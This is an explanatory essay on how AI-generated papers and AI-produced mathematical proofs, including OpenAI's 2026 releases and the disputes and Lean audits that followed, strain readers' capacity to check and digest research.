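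Complex writing adds to research debt because long sentences make more work for readers. It used to be a weak sign that the authors had taken care and knew their subject. Now anyone can produce it in seconds, so readers do the extra work but learn little from it about the paper's quality. ArXiv has complained of "a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers," as quoted in a report on its new limits (Gault, 2026).

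Kusumegi and colleagues warned that reviewers who can't judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation or university. That would bring back some of the disadvantage that AI had removed for people writing in a second language. Chu and Evans describe a similar mechanism, in which readers under pressure fall back on what they already recognize.

People can also use public health data to produce competent-looking papers in bulk. Large health surveys are often free to download and record hundreds of facts about each participant. A dataset with 200 variables contains 19,900 pairs, and someone could write a paper about whether each pair is related. If none of the pairs were related, about 995 would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. AI can run the analysis and fill in a standard article for each of these results, and an expert would have to look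 beyond the writing to notice that the findings were false.

### Is attention spreading or narrowing?

AI may also help people find papers they would have missed. Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Kusumegi and colleagues compared the behavior of people who reached arXiv from Bing and from Google before and after the change. Bing users became 26.3% more likely to open books than expected from the comparison with Google. They also opened newer papers and less-cited ones.

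The reference lists of authors who adopted AI changed slightly in the same direction. The works they cited were about four and a half months younger on average and had 2.34% less citation impact. This is still encouraging, because the opposite happens in the crowded fields that Chu and Evans studied, but it doesn't show that the authors had read what they cited.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that scientists who used AI produced more and got more attention, but that AI-driven research as a whole covered a smaller range of topics and led to less follow-on work. Most of the evidence comes from earlier kinds of AI, but the first data on language models looked similar.

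The two results are compatible because one is about reference lists and the other is about research topics. A scientist can cite more obscure papers while working on the same popular problem as everyone else. If many scientists do that, a field gets more papers on questions it has already studied heavily. Those papers are probably easier to understand but less worth the effort of reading.

### ArXiv's rule on review papers

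On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and 404 Media quoted its complaint that most were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

A good review article helps digest research by comparing results, discarding weaker versions of an idea and showing newcomers what matters. A list of summaries does hardly any of this, although it can look the same from the title and abstract. ArXiv was trying to keep out such lists, but its rule also delays useful reviews. In a subject that changes every few months, a guide that spends a year at a journal may be out of date when it appears.

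ArXiv gave no figures to support the rule, so *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) looked for some. It used a language model to sort papers into reviews and other research, then applied two existing methods for estimating how many were AI-written. The estimates for 2025 were 28.2% of computer science reviews and 18.9% of other papers with one method, and 43.3% and 23.3% with the other.

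ArXiv was therefore right that reviews were more likely to be AI-written. But there are so many more ordinary papers that Elazar and Antoniak estimated almost six times as many AI-written ordinary papers as AI-written reviews and position papers. ArXiv's rule restricting reviews and position papers also affects some subjects much more than others. These papers made up 49.2% of Computers & Society, which covers subjects such as education and ethics, but only 2.4% of computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak warned that Computers & Society could lose half its papers, though the loss could be smaller because researchers can still post a review once it has passed peer review.

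These estimates need some caution because the first method flagged 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had to correct for that. Both methods detect how someone wrote a paper, not whether it is worth reading, so they could flag a careful review that its author polished with AI but not a useless one in the author's own words.

### Limiting submissions

ArXiv has added other restrictions since then. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, because an academic email address was no longer enough. In May it announced one-year suspensions for people who submit AI output they haven't checked. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of invented references and model-generated notes to fill in the real numbers.

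On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up too much of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

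Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap, but October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, though one month is too short to tell. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. October's total would also have required at least 21,076 submitters at two papers each, so many people are submitting. The cap could still help moderators if it stops the few submitters who cause the most work.

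Avasthi objected that arXiv was letting its moderators' time, rather than the amount of science people are doing, determine how much science enters the record. With AI and automated laboratories, a researcher can now get from one question to the next in days. The criticism has some force, because the cap applies equally to an excellent third paper and a worthless one. ArXiv calls the policy a stopgap. But removing the cap wouldn't give anyone more time to read. Moderators would run short of time first, and other readers would follow.

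### Did most papers ever need readers?

One objection is that most papers never mattered much. Mathematics did fine in De Millo's day, when mathematicians ignored most new theorems. If nobody needed to read most of the 20,000 papers that arXiv received in September 2024, another 20,000 a month may make no difference.

Much research never needs distilling, so doubling the number of submissions generally falls far short of doubling research debt. Much of the growth seems to be sliced-up studies, annotated bibliographies and text that adds little. arXiv's totals are therefore a poor measure of how far human understanding has fallen behind.

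Even papers that nobody needs take up readers' time, because somebody has to look at them to find that out. ArXiv's moderators look first, then conference reviewers, then anyone who searches for the subject. Checking takes longer now that good prose is a weak sign of a good paper. AI tools might do some of the sorting, if people can trust their summaries.

In Chu and Evans's data, when electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the least-cited half received 43.7% of the citations, so other researchers were evidently finding uses for those papers. By 50,000 papers a year, that share had fallen by about half. The additional papers may have been worse, or equally good ones may have been overlooked. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would mean that the field was accumulating findings researchers hadn't absorbed.

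The objection doesn't apply to results that are correct and experts badly want to understand. AI systems began producing such results in mathematics in 2026, and a single result can occupy a whole field's readers for weeks.

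## Two AI releases in mathematics, May and August 2026: one explained at once, one disputed

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. Nine mathematicians posted a shorter version of the proof the same day, and other researchers soon built on it. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. Within a day a critic had posted a paper calling one of them invalid, and people were still circulating it in September.

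### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points, out of *n* points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one, each point far enough from the edges has four others one unit away. But it has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until one of these longer distances equals one turns every pair at that distance into a unit-distance pair.

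Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected fewer than *n* to the power 1 + ε pairs once *n* is large enough. The nine mathematicians recount the history in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In 1982, Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. Most people who worked on the problem tried to prove the conjecture.

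The model proved him wrong by generalizing his grid. Its points correspond to the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Many other number systems behave similarly. If a system contains a number *u* of absolute value 1, then any point *x* is one unit from *x* + *u*, so a system with a great many such numbers produces a great many unit distances.

Erdős's construction uses more and more primes in one number system, while the model's uses a fixed set of primes in a sequence of ever larger systems. The size of a system is its degree, roughly the number of whole numbers needed to specify one of its members. Suppose, with invented figures, that at degree *d* the model's construction gives at most 100ᵈ points and at least 110ᵈ pairs one unit apart. Then for every *d*, the number of pairs is at least *n* to the power log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, where *n* is the number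 of points. Any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to disprove the conjecture.

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explained why people had missed this. In any single number system, adding more points gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that other systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the degree grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

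### How mathematicians digested the proof

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked the result. They also consulted outside experts, including Daniel Litt, who was soon convinced and spent much of the following weekend trying variations. OpenAI announced the result on a Wednesday, so the mathematicians had at least several days to work on the proof beforehand.

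The mathematicians changed the argument as well as the wording. The model had used many primes at once, which required a delicate calculation to stop the number systems from spreading out too much. Sawin realized that a single prime, used repeatedly, would do. The model had also enlarged its number systems by factors of three. The mathematicians switched to factors of two, which simplified the notation, and found only a vague hint in the model's reasoning of why it hadn't done the same. The complete argument now takes a few pages. Victor Wang thought this had made checking easier, because people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer proof.

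Alon and colleagues also traced the proof's ideas to earlier work. At one step, the proof combines primes into more products than there are categories, so some products must share a category, and comparing them leads to numbers of absolute value 1. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to make number systems grow without spreading out, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the primes. Melanie Matchett Wood criticized the model's paper for not properly citing closely related work. She pointed out that readers would assume a human author who omitted such work hadn't known about it, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

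Sawin then examined two related problems and found serious obstacles to using the method on either. Thomas Bloom asked whether people now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has more to offer the subject than anyone had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a human had written it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that OpenAI had asked for these comments, not all of which were flattering.

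The main example in the digest gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. On the day of the announcement, Sawin (2026) posted *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, which raised the exponent to 1.014. A week later, renewed interest in the problem led Senger (2026) to publish *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, most of which dated from 2015 to 2021. The best upper bound is still proportional to *n* to the power 4/3, so nobody knows the true rate of growth.

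Bloom and Sawin then joined two other mathematicians in disproving the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. In June, Computational Complexity (2026) judged the work mostly human and the proof readable. The proof used algebraic number theory, which isn't a standard tool for that problem. OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, lists this paper and four others that followed the May result. So at least some researchers understood the new idea well enough to use it within weeks.

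### Ten results at once

The August results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. They covered subjects from sphere packing to quantum computing, and OpenAI wrote that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The manuscript ran to 249 pages, and the Lean files contained no unproved steps, according to Quartz (2026).

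In May, mathematicians had read the proof before anyone formalized it. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on the formalization blog Xena (2026), says the announcement came with statements from mathematicians who had checked the argument and believed it. A complete Lean version followed in late June. In August, the Lean proofs came out with the announcement, and OpenAI hoped mathematicians would then put the results in context.

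They did so for one result, on non-sofic groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to make another and each has an inverse. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a non-sofic group, until OpenAI's model constructed one. The Rényi Institute in Budapest drew attention to earlier work by two of its professors, Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó. MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture* records that Kun and Thom strengthened part of the argument and that Fournier-Facio constructed another example with additional properties.

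### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The disputed result concerned a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. Mathematicians can turn a group into a larger object, its von Neumann algebra, which also contains sums of the group's elements and limits of those sums. Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. For example, the binary pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group when they are added with carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 10, and any overflow is dropped. They form a different group with the same algebra when they are added without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00.

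Connes conjectured that this can't happen if a group meets two conditions. The first is ICC (infinite conjugacy classes). An infinite group is ICC if, for every element *g* except the identity, the products *hgh*⁻¹ include infinitely many different elements as *h* varies. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity. Roughly, if a group with this property acts on a space by rotations and barely moves some vector, it must leave some nonzero vector fixed.

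A counterexample needs two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* how OpenAI's model found one. The model combined the same group *H* with two different commutative groups. In one, adding any element to itself gives zero, as in addition without carrying. The other contains elements that take four copies to sum to zero, as 01 does with carrying. This difference distinguishes the combined groups but disappears in their algebras.

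The day after the release, J. L. Nielsen posted a critique, which QbitAI covered for Chinese readers in an article by 梦晨 (2026), *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*. Nielsen had traced about 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. In Nielsen's view, the lemmas about ICC dealt with a transformed version of the group, and Lean had certified a theorem that wasn't about Connes's conjecture. But Nielsen also wrote that whether the lemmas covered the actual group depended on how two parts of the construction fitted together, which was what the critique needed to settle.

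*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes the weeks that followed. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique looked machine-generated, and Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. As late as 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the critique's abstract on the social network Mathstodon, including its conclusion that the conjecture "remains open".

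The conjecture is false, and the evidence no longer depends on OpenAI's groups. Zhou found a different counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before the announcement. Zhou reorganized and checked the argument, and thanked several mathematicians for comments and one for reading the manuscript carefully. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a short paper on Anthropic's website, gives another counterexample and proves the ICC condition in about half a page. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also lists the conjecture as disproved.

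Nielsen's objection to OpenAI's groups was weak from the start. Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal theorem includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. If the lemmas hadn't covered the groups in the theorem, Lean would have rejected the proof for a missing step. Nielsen also wrote Lean proofs of the objections. Unless Lean is faulty, those proofs and OpenAI's must be about different groups or use different definitions, so the formal statements in Nielsen's critique needed auditing as much as OpenAI's did.

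Zhou's paper also explains what the counterexamples have in common. The algebra preserves less of the commutative group's structure than the group itself does, so it can fail to distinguish two different groups. Zhou adds that specialists had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad. A narrower version, about the groups that first motivated Connes, is unaffected.

### What Lean leaves for people to check

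Kallel is a strategic consultant and El Louadi works at a management school in Tunis. They aren't specialists in this mathematics, and they took no side in the dispute. They used it to argue that "the proof has been verified" can refer to three layers of checking:

- **Valid derivation:** every step follows from the rules. Lean checks this.
- **Faithful statement:** the formal theorem, with all its definitions, means what the original question meant. An expert checks this in a statement audit.
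- **Significance:** the result is new and matters. Researchers in the field decide this over time.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, shows how small a mismatch can be. Part of the argument included an error term with a constant that was meant to be the same for all packings, but one version allowed each packing to have its own. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

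Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over the statement audit completely. To compare a formal theorem with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and then someone would have to check that version. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a person has to make a judgement somewhere, not that the judgement has to take long.

They measured the files OpenAI released to see how much there was to read. The proofs totaled 20.6 MB and the separate statement files totaled 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The Connes statement was 223 lines long, and they thought the right reader could read it in an afternoon.

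But the statement files also contained 218 local definitions, which OpenAI's model had written instead of using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. An auditor has to compare each one with its standard meaning. The numbers varied a lot between results:

| Result | Local definitions in the statement |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's conjecture | 22 |
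| Non-sofic groups | 3 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |

The definition of property (T), one of 22 in the Connes file, shows what an auditor does. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, and this definition covers only spaces on the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi listed this restriction as something to check. It doesn't matter for the countable groups in question, because if property (T) fails for such a group, it fails on a space small enough to have a copy on the lowest level. A specialist could confirm this quickly, but someone who knew only Lean probably couldn't.

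The repository labelled the whole release "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI had reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledged that people might have read the statements without recording it. Quartz also reported that the files had no unproved steps, but the counts of bytes and definitions come only from Kallel and El Louadi. They saved a copy of the repository on 28 August and said the counts could be reproduced from its files.

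Their comparison of May with August is less reliable. It uses two cases from one company and pairs May's only result with the most contested of August's ten. The non-sofic result came from the same August release and had the same kind of review, and other mathematicians extended it. Their account also credits the May digest to five people working within a day, but nine people signed it and had seen the proof earlier, so it understates how much expert time the success took. Their main explanation is still plausible, because they found no sign that OpenAI had recruited readers in August, as it had before the May announcement.

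### Can audits keep up?

Kallel and El Louadi also compared how fast results can be produced with how fast people can audit them. If *g* is the cost of generating one certified claim, a budget *B* pays for *B*/*g* claims. If qualified readers have *H* hours and each audit takes *c* hours, they can complete *H*/*c* audits. AI is lowering *g*, but Kallel and El Louadi expect *c* and *H* to stay about the same, so unaudited claims pile up.

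Suppose a field has 200 reader-hours a month, an audit takes 20 hours, and someone spends $20,000 a month generating claims.

| Cost per claim | Reader-hours a month | Hours per audit | Claims a month | Audits a month | Growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $200 | 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| $200 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| $200 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

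The field keeps up when claims cost $2,000 each. At $200 each, its backlog grows by 90 claims a month, and doubling the reader-hours hardly helps. Cutting each audit to two hours stops the growth, but only until claims get cheaper again. At $20 each, an audit would have to take 12 minutes for the field to keep up.

The figures are illustrative, though OpenAI's announcement could support either $2,000 or $200 per result. OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), like Kallel and El Louadi, took this as the cost of each result, but it could also be the total for all ten. Neither figure includes failed attempts. Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had tried, and the newsletter writer Alberto quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that attempts on other major problems had failed. If each attempt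 costs $200 and nine in ten fail, each result costs $2,000 on average.

The supply of readers can grow more than Kallel and El Louadi assume, at least for a single exciting result. Litt had little experience with the unit distance problem before OpenAI contacted him, and Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of it. Wood thought that the same experts could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. A striking result can therefore attract readers from other fields. But they have to take the time from other work, so this is hard to repeat for ten results at once, let alone the 372 in an October release.

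Audits can also get faster. Kallel and El Louadi recommended using library definitions wherever they exist. An expert would then need to approve a definition only once, however many later theorems use it. When a release needs its own definition, its makers can prove in Lean that that definition is equivalent to a standard one, which would leave an auditor much less to compare.

Some claims also overlap. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of the same name, built on Google's Gemini, that had no internet access but arrived at the same central construction as the May proof. A reader who understands one version should need less time to understand the next. A second proof can also settle a question without anyone auditing the first, as Zhou's did for Connes's conjecture.

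The May proof has also become easier to read, because a later blog post, *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, explains the result and a related construction with as little algebraic number theory as possible. Its author used AI tools for initial summaries and help with the background. Someone still has to work through such a proof first, and the mathematician Martin Hairer told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that an AI's proof is right.

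Kallel and El Louadi went too far in arguing that machine checking doesn't reduce the total work of verification. By their own measurements, it left people 55.6 KB to read instead of 20.6 MB of proof to check. They were more convincing about what readers lose. Someone who checks a proof line by line also finds out whether the theorem says something sensible and may learn a new technique. A statement audit is quicker but teaches the auditor much less, so fewer people may want to do it.

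Even a field that kept up with its audits would still have to digest the results. If a digest like the one in May takes 200 hours, compared with 20 for an audit, the same field can produce one a month. Even at $2,000 per claim, nine of every ten results would then go undigested.

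## The release of 372 AI results in October 2026 and what readers made of them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted more than 700 manuscripts about 372 open problems, in subjects from number theory to quantum computing. Its August release had contained ten results.

An unreleased internal model produced the results, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release them. The company promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, and to improve the explanations and citations in future releases.

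### Solved, partly solved and withdrawn

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the figures in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%, or about 100. The remaining 37 or so may include results that improve on earlier work without settling the problem.

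The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues guessed, very roughly, that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. Neither figure seems to include the problems the model failed to solve. If a failure cost as much as a success, each result cost about 11 times as much, or between $1,100 and $11,000.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the original number of manuscripts as 722, while the mathematician Sophie Huiberts counted 719 several days later. The three withdrawals probably explain the difference.

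OpenAI withdrew those three on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Problems had thus turned up in about 2% of the manuscripts within four days. The true rate could be much higher, because hardly anyone had had time to read most of them closely.

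The withdrawals also showed how far one mistake can spread when new papers depend on one another. The model's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem has similar dependencies. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, and the new paper deals with fractions. It is 62 pages long and relies on two other results from the same release, so readers have to digest three unfamiliar papers to understand the whole argument. Nobody had confirmed either of the other results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

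Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the proofs came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on mathematics and AI, put the share at about a third. The two may have counted different things, since one problem can have several manuscripts. Either way, more than half the release had no complete formal proof at first, and OpenAI warned in its documentation that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". For the formalized results, Leech and colleagues said nobody had yet confirmed through a statement audit that the formal statements matched the original problems.

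### No zeros beyond 7/8

One of the results is about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The function takes a complex number *s*, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and gives another complex number. Its zeros are the values of *s* for which it gives zero, and they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1, so on a graph they lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis says they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

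Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the strip, and that sliver gets narrower higher up. The model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are arranged symmetrically, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. A theorem that rules out zeros with real parts above some fixed number less than 1 is called a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

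The theorem limits the error in a standard formula for estimating how many primes are smaller than a number *x*. The error is at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the estimate can be wrong by at most about 10⁷⁰, or by about 10⁴⁰ if the full Riemann hypothesis is true.

This theorem was unusually easy to check. OpenAI released a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues linked to an independent replication. The formal statement is nine lines long, compared with 223 for August's disputed result on Connes's conjecture, and it uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A number theorist who knows some Lean could probably audit the statement in minutes.

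None of this explains how the proof works. In his 8 October digest of some of the new results, the number theorist Frank Calegari called this one "a very strong intermediate result", as quoted by Leech and colleagues. He added that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison work together. Four other papers in the release cite it.

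### A shorter proof of a weaker theorem

In November, Ji's *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (2026) set out to give "a shorter, more readable proof". Ji's theorem is much weaker, since it only rules out zeros with real parts above 599/600, but the proof's outline shows how this kind of argument works.

Ji constructs a large sum that depends on a number *X* and estimates it in two ways. The first gives an upper limit for the whole sum, and the second splits it into a main term and some errors. The main term comes from a formula with the zeta function in the denominator, so a zero would mean dividing by zero. If there were a zero with real part β, the main term would have to grow about as fast as *X* to the power β. The two estimates together show that it can't grow faster than about *X* to the power 599/600, so no zero can have a real part greater than 599/600.

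The exponent 599/600 comes from the weakest estimate in the proof. On its own, the upper bound for the whole sum would limit the main term to *X* to the power 575/576, which is slightly better. But two of the errors are only small enough to give 599/600, so the theorem has that exponent.

Ji works with a related function for the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. It is the zeta function multiplied by another function that never becomes infinite, so every zero of the zeta function is also a zero of the product. OpenAI's proofs used special features of a different number system, built from √−3. Ji's proof shows that a quasi-Riemann hypothesis can be proved without those features, which someone reading only the original paper might not have realized.

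Ji attributes most of the saving in length to three choices:

- a version of the sum in which some awkward terms vanish
- a published theorem limiting how many zeros a family of related functions can have, in place of separate derivations
- a proof for one function instead of a whole family

Using the published theorem shortens the paper partly by omitting details, which interested readers still have to look up in the work Ji cites. The other two choices simplify the argument itself. This is distillation in Olah and Carter's sense, because Ji changed the mathematics as well as the wording and accepted a weaker theorem in exchange for a simpler argument.

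Other researchers tried to strengthen the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) uses the theorem to prove a stronger version of it. Once a proof has ruled out zeros beyond 7/8, one of its estimates can use a more favourable setting, which moves the boundary a little further. The new boundary then allows an even better setting. The paper's main conclusions also have Lean proofs.

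*Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also starts from the boundary of 7/8 and lowers it to 0.8748867, below the boundary of about 0.874957 in an earlier paper by Liu. The table shows how much of the strip is free of zeros under each theorem.

| Theorem | No zeros with real part above | Share of the strip without zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Ji | 599/600 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's companion paper | 11/12 | 16.7% |
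| OpenAI's main paper | 7/8 | 25% |
| *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* | 0.8748867 | 25.02% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1/2 | Everything except the centre line |

The smallest improvements probably taught readers the least. Someone can adjust a few parameters in a long proof, with or without AI, without learning why the rest works. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) may teach more because it extends the method to other number systems, which helps show what parts of the argument are essential.

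Mathematicians can also use the theorem without reading the proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) is about a constant that is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. It states the 7/8 result as an assumption, so that its theorem "does not depend on the fate of" OpenAI's manuscript. The assumption is used only once, to fix a starting value of 9/16. Mathematicians have long proved theorems that assume conjectures, and here the approach let the work continue before experts had absorbed the new proof.

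### Reading in October

Most readers first had to find out what had been released in their own subject. By 7 October Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, had compiled a selection for computer scientists. His *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) groups 188 papers into 103 families, each about one problem or a few related ones, and marks the families that have Lean proofs. It copies the papers' abstracts and adds short summaries, so a reader can tell in a few minutes which papers might be worth reading closely.

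The family of papers on the Unique Games Conjecture shows why this helps. The conjecture is, roughly, that a certain type of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately, and it has implications for many practical problems. Suppose a museum wants to put guards at corridor junctions so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary. One paper in the family proves that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that factor of two is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can do it unless many other problems that seem hard also have fast solutions. That paper doesn't rely on the proof of the conjecture, so readers interested in the guard problem can start there.

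On 8 October the website Proofs and Prompts began collecting mathematicians' first reactions. Its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) shows that some were better prepared than others to understand the solutions. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that seemed to him to have nothing in common. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, Hannah Alpert had extended their work, and the model used both papers. Someone who already knows the main idea has much less to learn from the new proofs than a newcomer, but few people know that idea as well as Sauer.

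Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all of the field's major open problems there. Henry Wilton named three results he cared about and said there were at least ten others. He hadn't read any of them in detail, but from a quick look he thought the quality of the writing varied wildly, and he expected checking and digesting them all to take months. He also thought the release damaged the mathematical community.

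In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) objected to the papers themselves. Huiberts argued that people who prove a theorem have a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and to explain important ideas better if earlier authors explained them badly. Huiberts accused OpenAI of neglecting attribution and of slicing its results into too many papers. The criticism of the slicing fits the work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is harder to follow as separate papers because the reader needs all three, better than it fits the Unique Games family, where separate papers are easier to use because a reader can skip the ones that aren't relevant.

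By the third week people were comparing different versions of the same ideas. On 19 October Terence Tao posted a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. Dirichlet *L*-functions are relatives of the zeta function, and a Siegel zero is a hypothetical zero of one of them that lies extremely close to 1. OpenAI's 7/8 theorem also rules out Siegel zeros, because it covers all Dirichlet *L*-functions. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed a way to compare the new arguments.

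Tao's test uses an old problem. For nine values of *d* (1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163), the whole numbers in the number system built from √−*d* factor into primes in only one way. Gauss believed there were no others, and Heegner proved it in 1952. A large tenth value would create a zero roughly 1/√*d* from 1. If no zero can be within 1/8 of 1, then √*d* can't be more than some fixed multiple of 8, though someone still has to work out the multiple.

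Tao asked people to use AI to calculate the limit that each new manuscript and each digest places on a tenth value, without using Heegner's method. Earlier methods had limited a tenth value to *e* to the power 7,000 and later to *e* to the power 55, about 8 × 10²³. The results would show which way of arranging the argument is strongest. A low enough limit would also give a new proof that Gauss's list is complete, since a computer could check the remaining values. AI would do the calculations, which people would find tedious, and mathematicians could then interpret why one version does better than another.

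On 24 October four mathematicians invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite OpenAI's papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *oai-math-revised* that the originals can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They set up a public website for revised versions and asked for volunteers to review each subject. OpenAI's May proof had nine readers. Matching that for each of the 372 problems would have required more than 3,300 readings, and the volunteers had to organize themselves after the release.

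### How many of the 372 have an explanation?

There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of the results someone has worked through and explained. Any count would depend on the standard used, since Calegari wrote a digest of several results, while Ji wrote a complete new proof of part of one. The zeta theorem is a poor guide to the rest because few of them are as famous.

Writing digests of all 372 results would be manageable in principle. If a good digest takes 200 hours, the total would be 74,400 hours, or about 41 people working full-time for a year. There are far more research mathematicians than that, and some of the partial solutions may not be worth that much effort.

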